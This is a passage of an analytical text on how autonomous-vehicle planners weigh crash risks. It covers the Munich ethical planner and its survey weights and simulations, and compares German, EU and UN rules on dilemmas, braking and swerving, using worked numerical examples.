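In the corrected form that Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives, the risk cost is

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B ÷ n) J_R

Because of the minus sign, the planner gives less weight to risks faced by people who bear responsibility. If a cyclist runs a red light and r is 0.5, the total-risk term counts half of that cyclist's risk. Since r never reaches 1, endangering someone never counts as a gain. Motorists always get a small r because their vehicles bring more danger to the road. The researchers admit that responsibility is hard to judge from a car's sensors, which can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger.

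The fifth principle, a maximum acceptable risk, works as a constraint. The planner rejects any trajectory above the limit when a physically possible, collision-free one is below it. When there is none, the planner ignores comfort and travel time and compares the remaining trajectories on risk alone.

### Total risk against the worst-off

Two simple principles can lead to different decisions about the child and the cyclist. The risks below are a new set of invented numbers.

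| Action | Child | Cyclist | Passenger | Total risk | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Swerve | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

A planner that minimises total risk brakes, because the total is 0.14 for braking and 0.16 for swerving. A planner that protects the worst-off person swerves, because that lowers the highest risk to any one person from 0.14 to 0.08. Both planners use the same forecasts and the same harm model, so better sensors wouldn't determine which planner to use. Somebody has to decide how much extra total risk is acceptable to spare one person a large share of it.

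The Munich planner's choice depends on its weights. In this example, J_B is 0.047 for braking and 0.053 for swerving, while J_E is 0.093 for braking and 0.053 for swerving. If only these two terms counted, the car would swerve whenever w_E was more than a sixth of w_B.

The maximin term measures how severe a harm could be, regardless of its probability. Suppose the child's 0.14 comes from a 70% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.2, the cyclist's 0.08 from a 10% chance with a harm of 0.8, and the passenger's 0.08 from a 20% chance with a harm of 0.4. The gravest possible harm is then 0.2 for braking and 0.8 for swerving, so this term favours braking. "Protect the worst-off" can therefore mean swerving, if the worst-off person is the one with the highest risk, or braking, if it is the one who could suffer the worst injury.

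Geisslinger and colleagues left the weights open in their article and gave all the principles equal weight for testing. For his dissertation, Geisslinger used an online survey to look for weights. Each of its nine questions showed two people and two options, with a probability and a severity of harm for each person. This corrected a weakness of the Moral Machine, which had covered only deaths that were certain to happen. The survey also left out all personal characteristics. A program searched for the three weights that best fitted each participant's answers. The average weights across 247 people were 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for maximin and 11.7% for equality.

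With those weights, the car in the example brakes unless γ is above about 25. Without the maximin term, it would swerve, though the two options would score almost the same. A member of the public told the three percentages could hardly have predicted either result.

### Two thousand simulated scenarios

The researchers ran the planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from the United States, Europe, China and elsewhere. Some came from recorded traffic, and others were designed by hand to be dangerous. The researchers compared their planner with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner with no risk term.

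With equal weights, the ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish planner, but exposed others, especially vulnerable road users, to much less. These results cover the 100 highest risks in each group. In the simulated crashes, other road users suffered similar harm under both planners.

Geisslinger's dissertation repeats the comparison using the survey weights and also tests each principle alone. The table gives H summed over all the crashes, so a total of 15 means roughly 15 expected serious injuries.

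| Planner | Own car | Other road users | Of these, vulnerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

The ethical and selfish planners differ by only 2% in total harm, but the selfish one causes more than twice as much harm to vulnerable road users. Hölzer warns that an overall safety gain can hide this kind of shift in risk from a car's occupants to the people around it.

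These simulations show little practical benefit from mixing principles. In the table, minimising total risk alone did slightly better than the ethical planner for the car itself and for other road users as a whole, and only slightly worse for vulnerable ones (1.58 against 1.50). Maximin alone did little better than ignoring risk, perhaps because it gave priority to avoiding grave but very unlikely injuries. The case for adding equality and maximin to the cost function therefore has to rest mainly on moral argument.

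Adding a maximum acceptable risk of 10⁻⁵ to Geisslinger's ethical planner kept the car out of risky situations and cut total harm from 15.21 to 12.00. This reduction was about ten times as large as the one from switching from the selfish weights to the ethical ones, but the distribution of harm between the groups hardly changed. A stricter limit of 10⁻⁶ raised the total to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this to the other vehicles in the simulation, which follow fixed paths and so will drive into a car that slows down or stops.

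Real drivers would often brake for the car, but the simulated ones never do. This affects all of these results and kept the researchers from testing the responsibility principle. The numbers of injuries are also small. For vulnerable road users, the ethical and selfish planners differ by about two expected serious injuries in 2,000 scenarios, which a few unusual crashes could account for. According to *Autonomous driving*, the Technical University of Munich's press release about the original article, the team planned to follow the simulations with road tests in a research vehicle called EDGAR.

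### Are these the right principles?

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) responded to the planner in the same journal, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) report the criticism that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) report the criticism that such planners lack transparency about how their designers select the principles, how the software resolves conflicts between them, and how the results fit the law and public expectations.

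Rawls applied maximin to the question of how a society should arrange its basic institutions, such as its constitution and its economy. He imagined people choosing the principles of justice together, without knowing their own place in society. The planner instead uses maximin to split a risk between two strangers in the next second. It keeps the focus on the worst outcome but drops nearly everything that Rawls used to justify it.

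Geisslinger's dissertation contains a defence of using several principles, though not a point-by-point reply. He argues that each principle alone gives absurd answers in some cases:

- Minimising total risk would give one person a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm, rather than give two people a 50% chance each of a harm of 0.6.
- Equality would choose certain, maximal harm to two people over a 10% chance of slight harm to one, because the first option treats them the same.
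- Maximin would accept certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 in order to avoid a 50% chance of a harm of 1.0 to each person.

A mixture of principles can avoid these extremes, and the European Commission's expert group also recommended shared principles in 2020. Geisslinger chose his principles by asking whether they fitted existing law and guidelines and whether a planner could compute them. He rejected others, including choosing at random, which he thought would be hard to justify when the planner had already found a better trajectory. He concedes that his method can't guarantee a complete list. He points out that some set of weights could reproduce all nine answers of 80.6% of the survey's participants, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random.

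This is a fair answer to the complaint that the principles conflict, since a principle that always agreed with the others would add nothing to the cost function. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about transparency. The examples show that each principle needs some check, but they don't show that a weighted sum is the right check or how large the weights should be. Anyone can read the code and see how the planner resolves a conflict, but not why it resolves it that way. Suryana and colleagues have a similar problem. They scored four ways for a car to deal with a slow cyclist from the perspectives of a policymaker, a driver and the cyclist, and the best option changed with the weight they gave each perspective.

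### Risk from other people's point of view

Tolksdorf and colleagues, who published their planner in February 2026, raise a different objection, that existing planners calculate risk only from the car's own perspective. For example, a self-driving car may overtake through another driver's blind spot and cut in ahead. Its sensors show a safe gap, but the other driver didn't know the car was there.

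Their planner therefore makes two risk estimates for each possible collision. The first uses the car's uncertainty about the other road user, and the second uses an estimate of that road user's uncertainty about the car. Each also reflects how severe the collision would be for the party concerned. The planner has three modes. The egoistic mode minimises the risk from the car's perspective, the altruistic mode minimises it from everyone else's, and the collective mode minimises the average of the two.

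The researchers ran 683 scenarios, mostly at T-junctions, from the simulation library that the Munich team used, and varied how well other road users could predict the car. Compared with the egoistic mode, the collective mode reduced the risk cost to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic mode had the highest total risk cost because it put so much risk on the car itself.

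In one merging scenario, the car in collective mode accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, and slowed down to wait for a larger gap when they couldn't. The mode therefore didn't always make the car more cautious. Considerate human drivers adjust in a similar way, but considering only the car's own risk would give no reason to do so.

Tolksdorf and colleagues go too far when they say that the Munich planner ignores differences in severity between the two parties. In the earlier example, its velocity formula gives the child a change in velocity about fifty times the car's. They are right that the planner doesn't estimate what other people can see.

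Their evidence is also limited, because the percentages measure risk as the planner calculates it, not injuries. The researchers set the other road users' uncertainty by hand, because good models of it don't exist yet, and the simulated vehicles again didn't react to the car. Since surprised drivers in the simulation never brake or swerve, their surprise can't cause a crash, and the simulation can't show whether reducing surprise prevents crashes. The collective mode also involves a value judgement, because averaging the two perspectives gives the car's risk and other people's risk equal weight. Equal weighting is a reasonable choice, but someone with the authority to make that choice still has to do so.

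### Who sets the weights, and how good are the estimates?

The designers of both kinds of planner would rather leave the most important choices to others. Censi and colleagues think national and global regulation should set the priorities among safety and liability rules after a public debate, and that "it should not be up to engineers to choose these important aspects". They fix only the position of human safety, which they rank first. Geisslinger and colleagues want all road users to agree on the weights. But they also suggest that countries, cultures and even individual users might have their own weights, which would bring back the problems of the ethical knob.

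Geisslinger's survey doesn't provide that agreement. Most participants were German men in their twenties, recruited largely through social media and the original article. Their answers also varied widely, with weights for maximin spanning about 85 percentage points. Geisslinger calls the average a compromise rather than a consensus. He suggests that a future survey ask people whether they could accept a given setting, instead of which setting they prefer. That seems a better question, because everyone has to live with the policy.

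Lawmakers would find a ranking easier to handle than a set of weights. A parliament can debate whether a car should give priority to avoiding collisions that would be its own fault, but it can't sensibly debate whether w_E should be 0.12 or 0.20, especially when the effect also depends on γ. A maximum acceptable risk would be harder to debate than a ranking but easier than weights. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that speed limits already set one indirectly, by allowing some danger in exchange for faster traffic. A legislature could set one openly, provided the car's risk estimates are accurate enough for a figure like 10⁻⁵ to be meaningful.

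At present, these planners' risk estimates are probably not accurate. The Munich planner accounts for uncertainty in its forecasts of where others will go, but not for errors in detecting people or locating the car. Geisslinger notes that the forecasts also assign some probability to places where nobody can drive, so the planner underestimates the probability of a collision on the road.

The harm model also has gaps. The car can't detect how many people are in another vehicle, where they are sitting or what airbags they have, so a full minibus counts as one road user. H also treats every injury above the threshold alike, so a 20% chance of a broken thigh bone scores the same as a 20% chance of death. The researchers chose this because they didn't want to rank death against lifelong disability. They also deliberately left out age, although an old person's bones break more easily than a young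 adult's at the same speed.

Rough estimates may be good enough for ordinary driving. Giving a cyclist more room is safer whatever the exact shape of the harm curve. Dilemmas need more accurate estimates because the risks of the options can be close. In the earlier example, the car that minimises total risk brakes because the child's risk is 0.14 and the combined risk of swerving is 0.16. If the planner has underestimated the child's risk and the true figure is just above 0.16, that car should have swerved.

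## Germany's ban on weighing people by personal characteristics

In July 2021 Germany passed the first national law for level 4 vehicles. It bans cars from ranking people by personal characteristics but doesn't specify what weights engineers should use. The ban came from an expert commission, which couldn't agree on whether a car may consider how many people it would harm.

### Four rules from 2017

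In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed 14 people to the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, led the commission, whose members included lawyers, a Catholic bishop, the president of the national automobile club, and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. In 2017 it published 20 rules, four of which matter most for dilemmas.

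Rule 2 puts the protection of individuals above all other utilitarian considerations. It also allows the state to license automated driving only if the technology promises to do less harm than human drivers do.

Rule 7 gives human life priority over everything else the law protects. A car must accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to a person. The Commission noticed that this rule can go wrong, since the property damage might include rupturing a road tanker or cutting off a city's electricity. It kept the rule because engineers could implement it with existing technology and it would work in most cases.

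Under Rule 8, nobody can write a standard answer to a genuine dilemma, such as a choice between one life and another, because the right decision depends on the particular situation, including people's unpredictable behaviour. The rule also reflects German criminal law, which separates whether an act was wrong from whether the person deserves blame. A driver who kills a pedestrian to save his own life acts unlawfully, but a court may excuse him because he was under pressure that a programmer doesn't face. The Ethics Commission concluded that courts' judgements after the event can't easily be turned into instructions written beforehand.

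German lawyers had been discussing such cases for a century. Kirchmair recounts that in 1915 the jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who can no longer stop and can only choose whom to hit. Kohler asked whether a court could punish the driver and answered "certainly not". In 1951 Hans Welzel described a railway official who diverts a runaway freight car from a full passenger train and kills three workers on a siding. The Ethics Commission treated Welzel's case as the trolley problem, which Kirchmair thinks was a mistake. Kohler and Welzel asked whether to punish one person for one act. A court could reasonably acquit the railway official without recommending that every railway install a machine to do the same.

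Rule 9 has four parts:

- Software may not distinguish between people by personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution).
- It may not offset victims, which means counting some people's lives against others'.
- Writing software with the general aim of causing fewer injuries "may be justifiable".
- People involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who aren't.

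The second and third parts seem hard to reconcile. If three pedestrians are in front of a car and one is standing to the side, software written to reduce the number of injuries would steer towards the one, which looks like the offsetting that the rule prohibits.

The last part is also unclear, because the Commission didn't define who counts as uninvolved. A pedestrian on the pavement probably does, and the passenger of the self-driving car probably doesn't. The cyclist in the earlier example could be either, because she takes part in traffic but had nothing to do with the child stepping into the road.

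### The hijacked aircraft

The ban on offsetting follows a Federal Constitutional Court judgment of February 2006. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament had authorised the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane if terrorists meant to use it as a weapon. The court struck down this power, relying on the right to life and on Article 1(1) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which makes human dignity inviolable. As the Ethics Commission summarised the ruling, the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that would reduce them to instruments. The Commission knew that some lawyers and philosophers reject the judgment, but it thought lawmakers should follow it.

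The Commission then gave a reason why the judgment might not apply to cars. A fighter pilot knows which passengers he is about to kill, whereas a programmer works long before the crash and does not know who the victims will be. If the software lowers every road user's risk equally, it is in everyone's interest beforehand, including that of the people it later kills. The Commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk but harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

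A calculation with invented numbers shows why the word "equally" matters. In a town of 100,000 people, ten dilemmas occur each year, each with three people ahead of the car and one to the side, and whoever the car hits will die. If the cars stay on course, 30 people die each year, and if they swerve, 10 die. When every resident is equally likely to be in any of the four positions, swerving cuts each person's yearly risk from 30 in 100,000 to 10 in 100,000, so everyone should want the cars to swerve.

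Now suppose the person to the side is always one of the town's 5,000 cyclists, and the groups of three are always pedestrians who never cycle. Swerving still saves 20 lives a year, but it raises a cyclist's risk from zero to 1 in 500, so the cyclists have good reason to object. The programmer doesn't know the victims' names, but she can predict which group they will come from. Real traffic lies between the two cases, because cyclists tend to travel alone and bus passengers don't. The argument from unknown victims is a good one if swerving lowers everyone's risk, but somebody has to check whether it does.

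The Ethics Commission wrote that human lives must not be offset against one another even in an emergency, that each individual is "sacrosanct", and that nobody has a duty to die for others. But it allowed for a possible exception when several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many of them the car can save. In that case, the Commission said, it seemed reasonable to demand the fewest deaths possible.

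This exception would cover a skidding car that is about to hit three people and could steer to hit only one of them. It probably wouldn't cover swerving into the cyclist, who is safe until the car turns towards her. The Commission admitted that it had reached no consensus on these cases and asked for more research. Kirchmair finds the passage confusing, and it does seem to combine two opposing views without reconciling them.

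### Section 1e, clause by clause

The German parliament turned some of these rules into law in the Autonomous Driving Act of 2021, which added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. Under section 1e(2) no. 2, a vehicle with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system. In the wording of the 2021 act, as Kirchmair translates it, the system must meet three conditions:

- (a) It "is designed to avoid and reduce harm".
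- (b) If it can't avoid harming one legal interest or another, it takes their importance into account, "with the protection of human life having the highest priority". Legal interests are the things the law protects, such as life, health and property.
- (c) If the unavoidable alternatives all concern human life, it "does not provide for further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics".

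Kirchmair's version of clause (c) refers to "harm" to human life, but the German word is *Gefährdung* (endangerment), which Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) translate as "risk" in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*. "Risk" suits planning software better because the software works with probabilities. The clause would almost never apply if it covered only deaths that were certain to happen. Because it covers endangerment, it applies whenever every option puts somebody's life at risk.

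In the case of the child and the cyclist, clause (a) requires the car to brake, since braking makes the impact much less harmful. The clause doesn't settle whether the car should also steer. Steering reduces the expected harm to the child but increases it for the cyclist and the passenger, and the clause gives no method for adding these up.

If the adjacent lane contained parked bicycles instead of a cyclist, clause (b) would require the car to wreck them, provided this didn't put the passenger's life at risk. The clause also seems to separate death from injury. A planner that ranks collisions by fault, like the one nuTonomy's engineers simulated, would brake even if braking killed the child and swerving only bruised the cyclist. That result is hard to reconcile with giving life the highest priority. The Munich planner's harm score treats a broken thigh bone and a death alike, so it would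 need a finer scale to separate deaths from serious injuries.

Clause (c) forbids the planner from giving the child extra weight for being young, even though most visitors to the Moral Machine wanted to spare the young. But it doesn't determine whether the car should swerve or brake. In the first example with invented risks, a planner that counted everyone equally swerved, while another braked because it gave the cyclist extra weight for having been in no danger. Both planners seem to comply with clause (c), since having been in no danger isn't a personal characteristic like age or sex.

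The same reasoning suggests that a planner may consider who caused the danger, as the Munich planner does through its responsibility term, because running a red light is behaviour rather than a personal characteristic. A helmet is harder to classify. Rule 9 doesn't list it, but the list in Rule 9 isn't part of the act.

A government decree of June 2022 added a rule about passengers, known as the "Mercedes rule" after the company's retracted statement of 2016. If a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's, it must not protect those people less than the occupants. An owner in Germany therefore couldn't set an ethical knob to count the passenger's risk three times. The rule doesn't forbid the reverse, so a company could apparently sell a car that counts its passengers for less. A law requiring this might be unconstitutional. Kirchmair quotes the legal scholars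 Jutta Stender-Vorwachs and Hans Steege, who argue that requiring cars to put occupants' lives second would violate the occupants' dignity.

### May the car count?

Section 1e does not settle whether a car should treat two children in its path differently from one. Parliament adopted Rule 9's ban on weighing personal characteristics but not its ban on offsetting victims against one another, and it didn't require cars to save the larger group either. Kirchmair suspects that disagreement within the Ethics Commission deterred lawmakers from settling the question.

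Most German legal scholars read Article 1(1) of the constitution as a strict ban on offsetting one life against another. On that reading, a manufacturer couldn't defend counting lives by arguing that two deaths are more harm than one and that clause (a) requires the system to reduce harm. Eric Hilgendorf, the criminal lawyer who chaired the Ethics Commission's working group on unavoidable harm, thinks that saving many people can't justify killing one, but that there is still a legal and moral duty to keep the number of deaths as low as possible. This distinction might help a court decide whom to blame, but it is less useful to an engineer, who has to program the car either to steer towards the one person or not.

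Kriebitz and colleagues, including Christoph Lütge, who was a member of the Ethics Commission, conclude that the act doesn't handle unavoidable accidents well. They describe the law as a proof of concept, meant mainly for commercial and public transport in approved areas, and expect parliament to amend it. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), which compares German, EU, UN and British rules, is more critical. It finds that the German act and decree create significant legal uncertainty for developers because their wording is ambiguous and sometimes contradictory.

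### The European version

EU law contains a similar ban in Regulation 2022/1426, which the European Commission adopted in August 2022. The regulation sets the technical requirements for approving the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Besides this type approval, some member states have their own procedure for licensing level 4 vehicles to operate in defined areas, according to an overview by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

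Annex II of the regulation covers emergencies. The system must detect the risk of a collision and brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and minimise risks to occupants and other road users. The table compares the main provisions, as adopted in 2022, with the German ones.

| Question | Ethics Commission's rules, 2017 | German act and decree, 2021–22 | EU regulation, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
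| Does life come before property? | Yes | Yes | Not stated in the emergency rules |
| May the car weigh personal characteristics? | No | No | No |
| May it put its occupants first? | Not by sacrificing uninvolved people | No | No |
| May it count people? | Disputed | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |

Kirchmair points out that whether a car may consider the number of people at risk depends on how one reads the duty to "minimise risks". The duty could require the car to steer towards the smaller group, or only to do its best for everyone without trading one person against another.

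The EU regulation also requires the car's strategy for avoiding or softening a collision to account for road users' vulnerability. This seems to conflict with the ban on weighing people by personal characteristics, because old people are easier to injure than young ones. The two provisions are compatible if "vulnerability" refers to how people travel. A car may then treat a cyclist as more fragile than a driver, but not an old cyclist as more fragile than a young one. The Munich planner's two harm curves work this way. This reading seems the most sensible, though it means the car ignores a real difference in how badly old and young people get hurt.

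### Dignity and the duty to protect life

Supporters of a strict ban on offsetting lives against each other start from Immanuel Kant's idea that a person must never be treated merely as a means to someone else's end. They argue that if each life has absolute value, two lives can't be worth more than one, and a state that requires a car to kill one person to save two treats that person as a tool.

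German history strengthens this view. Kirchmair reports that Hilgendorf traces the legal position to the murder of mentally ill people under the Nazis. In the trials after the war, some doctors claimed that they had handed over a few patients to save the others, which in many cases turned out to be a lie. That experience is a reason to distrust anyone who claims to have sacrificed a few people for the good of the rest.

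Kirchmair argues that Germany should nevertheless regulate dilemmas more fully, and that European human rights law supports this. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids states to take life intentionally, with narrow exceptions. It also requires them to take reasonable precautions against known deadly dangers, for example by setting an alcohol limit for drivers. Kirchmair reasons that this duty requires states to allow self-driving cars if they prevent deaths. States must then also regulate how the cars crash, he argues, because private companies have no authority over life and death.

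He goes on to argue that no policy avoids responsibility for deaths:

- If the law forbids cars to save the larger group, the state lets more people die than necessary.
- If the law requires it, the state shares responsibility for the deaths in the smaller group.
- If cars must always stay on course, the larger group dies whenever it happens to be in front.
- If cars choose at random, more people die over the years than if cars always saved the larger group.
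- If the law has no rule, as in Germany, companies decide.

Kirchmair thinks that Article 2 neither requires nor forbids programming cars to save the larger group, and that a country which chose to do so could defend the choice. He considers the aircraft judgment a poor guide because shooting down a plane means certain death for everyone on board, whereas swerving a car changes people's chances of being harmed. He cites a 2011 case before the European Court of Human Rights about the Moscow theatre siege, in which Russian forces pumped gas into a building full of hostages. The court accepted the use of gas, although it could kill, partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving. Kirchmair concedes that the gas was also meant to rescue the people it endangered. This weakens the comparison considerably, because swerving towards a cyclist is not meant to help the cyclist.

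His best point is that when the law has no rule, somebody else makes the decision. It is less clear that the duty to protect life requires a rule about numbers. A state could reasonably claim to have taken precautions if it made cars drive slowly near pedestrians and brake hard in emergencies, which would save far more people than a rule for the rare case where a car must hit either one person or two. In Rule 5, the Ethics Commission similarly tells designers to prevent dilemmas through defensive and anticipatory driving.

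In one of his weaker supporting arguments, Kirchmair suggests that treating one life as equal to several would, taken to the extreme, allow the extinction of humanity, because one person can't reproduce alone. Such an extreme case is rarely relevant to traffic law.

### Rules that code can follow

A law can also fail because engineers can't translate it into code. In 2023 Kirchmair wrote that lawmakers who want to regulate software will have to "put numbers in the law". He and two researchers from the Swedish institute RISE developed this argument in *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, not to Humans* (Sütfeld, Bronson and Kirchmair, 2025). They analyse what German and EU rules would require of a car in three traffic scenarios where ethical, legal and practical demands conflict, and find the rules incomplete and exceptionally vague. Lawmakers wrote the rules for human readers,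 who can interpret an abstract phrase, without considering that a car perceives its surroundings imperfectly and can only estimate what will happen next. If regulators don't turn these phrases into numbers, manufacturers will have to, and Sütfeld and colleagues think private companies should not make ethical decisions that affect public safety.

Clause (b) illustrates the problem. Suppose a car is passing a pedestrian on a narrow street, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing her, and can remove that risk only by scraping a parked van. If life always has the highest priority, the car must scrape the van. A car that always followed this rule would often damage property to avoid tiny risks, so its makers have to choose a level below which they ignore a risk to life. One company might ignore risks below 1 in a million and another those below 1 in 10,000. The first company's car would scrape the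 van and the second's would drive on, yet both companies could say that they put life first.

Clause (c) is harder to translate into software than it looks. Suppose the prediction software gives a child at the kerb a 10% chance of stepping out and an adult a 2% chance. If the expected harm from stepping out is 0.5 for each, the child's risk is 0.05 and the adult's is 0.01. The planner will keep further away from the child, even if that means passing closer to the adult. It gives both people the same weight, but the child's age still affects the result. A court would have to decide whether this counts as weighting by a personal characteristic.

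A rule written for software could resolve the question directly. For example, it could let the planner use age to estimate the probability of a collision but require it to weigh everyone's risk equally. The rule would also have to specify whether the planner may use age to estimate harm. If it may, the planner will tend to steer away from old people and towards young ones.

The present rules exclude some of the worst options. A company that programmed its cars to spare the young, or to protect buyers at the expense of pedestrians, would plainly break German and EU law. Sütfeld and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the rules fail to guide or limit cars "in any meaningful way". But they are right about the remaining options, since two companies can obey the same clauses and build cars that make opposite choices between the child and the cyclist.

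Precise rules have drawbacks too. A parliament that wrote a number into the law would rely on risk estimates that are still rough, and it might have to amend the law every time the sensors improved. Ordinary traffic law uses open terms that courts interpret case by case. But courts interpret them after a crash, when the same software may already be running in thousands of cars. The difficulty also extends well beyond dilemmas. *A Qualitative Analysis of the German Road Traffic Regulations (StVO)* (2025) notes that Germany's general traffic rules are still written mainly for human drivers, and that automatically checking whether a car obeys them remains a key challenge.

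Hölzer agrees that programmers should be able to use the regulation, but complains that Paulo and Kirchmair's book only hints at how to write it. He proposes that cars brake by default in a crash rather than take evasive action. He sees little reason to program cars to redirect harm when philosophers can't explain why that would be permissible, since even Thomson changed her mind about diverting the trolley. Engineers could implement a braking default without estimating anyone's worth or counting the people at risk. They would still need to know when a car may swerve, for instance into an empty lane, which the United Nations' vehicle regulations address in technical terms.

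## United Nations rules on braking, swerving and unavoidable collisions

United Nations Regulation 157 includes a rule for when a car that brakes by default may steer instead. The regulation covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself along a motorway at level 3 while the driver looks away. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) publishes the regulation, but countries outside Europe, such as Japan, also use its rules. In June 2026 a UNECE forum adopted much broader rules for driverless vehicles. These rely less on fixed tests and more on the manufacturer's argument that its vehicle is safe enough.

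### When a car may leave its lane

The first version of the regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), capped the speed at 60 km/h and confined emergency swerves to the car's own lane. A revision, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows speeds up to 130 km/h. It also lets a car cross a lane marking in an emergency if its sensors cover the front, sides and rear well enough to judge the danger.

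Swerving becomes more useful as speed rises, because a car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, while the distance it needs to swerve grows in proportion to speed. The table assumes a 0.2-second delay, braking at 8 m/s² as in the earlier example, and a hard swerve that accelerates the car sideways at 5 m/s² to move it two metres.

| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to move two metres sideways |
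|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 14.8 m | 15.2 m |
| 90 km/h | 44.1 m | 27.4 m |
| 130 km/h | 88.7 m | 39.5 m |

At 50 km/h, steering around a stopped car takes about as much road as stopping behind it. At 130 km/h, steering takes less than half as much road as stopping, so a car that could only brake would hit things that steering would avoid.

The regulation reserves these swerves for an "imminent collision risk", meaning a collision that the car can't avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s². Hölzer lists three conditions from paragraph 5.3.5 that the swerve must then meet:

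- It is at least as safe for the car's occupants and other road users as braking.
- It doesn't cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the car's predicted path.
- It doesn't force another vehicle in the target lane to brake unmanageably hard.

The regulation would never apply to the child and the cyclist, because it covers only roads that are closed to both. But Hölzer expects the rules for lower levels of automation to shape those for higher ones, so its conditions are still worth applying to this case. The car would have to brake at more than 10 m/s² to stop in time, so the risk is certainly imminent.

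Whether the swerve meets the first condition depends on how one reads "at least as safe". In the first set of invented numbers, braking gives the child a risk of 0.30, while swerving gives the cyclist a risk of 0.20 and the passenger 0.05. If the manufacturer adds everyone's risk together, swerving is safer (0.25 against 0.30). If the swerve must be at least as safe for the occupants and for everyone else separately, it fails, because braking puts the passenger at no risk.

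The second condition rules out swerving into the cyclist, because she is in the car's predicted path. The manufacturer still has to interpret the rule, because the planner can only estimate the probability that a swerve will cause a collision. Suppose the cyclist's 0.20 comes from a 25% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.8. A 25% chance is surely too high to ignore, but the manufacturer would still have to decide whether 1% or 0.01% is low enough.

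The third condition would matter if the cyclist weren't there and a van were coming up from behind in the adjacent lane. The regulation puts numbers on this for ordinary lane changes. The driver behind should not have to brake harder than 3 m/s², and gets 1.4 seconds to start braking if the car moved over without warning. The gap must never shrink below the distance the car covers in one second. For a car at 50 km/h and a van at 70 km/h, this works out to a gap of about 27 m at the start:

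- Distance the van gains in 1.4 seconds: 5.56 × 1.4 = 7.8 m.
- Distance it gains while braking to the car's speed: 5.56² ÷ (2 × 3) = 5.1 m.
- Distance the car covers in one second: 13.9 m.

An emergency swerve presumably allows a smaller gap, since the van's driver may have to brake hard as long as the braking is manageable.

A swerve must meet all three conditions, while braking doesn't have to meet any. Like nuTonomy's ranking by fault, the second condition doesn't take into account how badly each person would be hurt. So the conditions contain a value judgement that people who are out of danger should be kept out of it. Regulators wrote that judgement without mentioning anyone's age or worth, and an engineer can program most of it. It is easier to accept on a motorway, where most of the people at risk are inside cars and wearing seat belts.

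### The skilled driver behind the tests

Regulation 157 forbids the system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". In the 2021 version, the standard for situations without a specific test is how well a "competent and careful human driver" could minimise the risks.

Guidance attached to the regulation specifies how quickly this driver reacts and how hard the driver brakes. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge that another vehicle is a danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². If the model driver could have avoided a crash, the system should avoid it too.

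The model is meant for motorway events, such as another car cutting in, but it can also be applied to the example of the child. At 50 km/h the model driver covers 16 m before the brakes come on, so he hits a child 12 m away at full speed. The automated car hits the child at about 24 km/h, which is much better than the standard requires. The model driver only ever brakes, so the model can't be used to decide whether a car should swerve.

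For a car that cuts in, the 2023 version gives a formula. The system must avoid the collision if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the difference in speed, is greater than

(difference in speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²)) + 0.35 s

The first term is the time to collision at which braking at 6 m/s² is just enough to remove the speed difference, and the second allows for a delay before braking. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and another car cuts in at 40 km/h. The difference is 5.56 m/s, so the threshold is 0.46 + 0.35 = 0.81 seconds, or a gap of about 4.5 m. If the gap is larger, the system must avoid a crash, provided the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. If the gap is smaller, the system must still try to avoid a crash, but the formula no longer guarantees success.

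The regulation has similar rules for pedestrians, who sometimes walk onto motorways. Up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. At higher speeds, it need only have strategies to reduce the potential for a collision. These rules define which crashes a manufacturer must prevent. For other crashes, UNECE requires the system to keep minimising risks to occupants and other road users, but does not explain how to trade one group's risk against the other's.

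### Should braking be the default?

Hölzer goes further than Regulation 157 and argues that braking should be the default response in every crash scenario. He says the article gives his own views, but his employer, Mercedes-Benz, would benefit from such a rule because braking is easier to build, test and defend in court than swerving.

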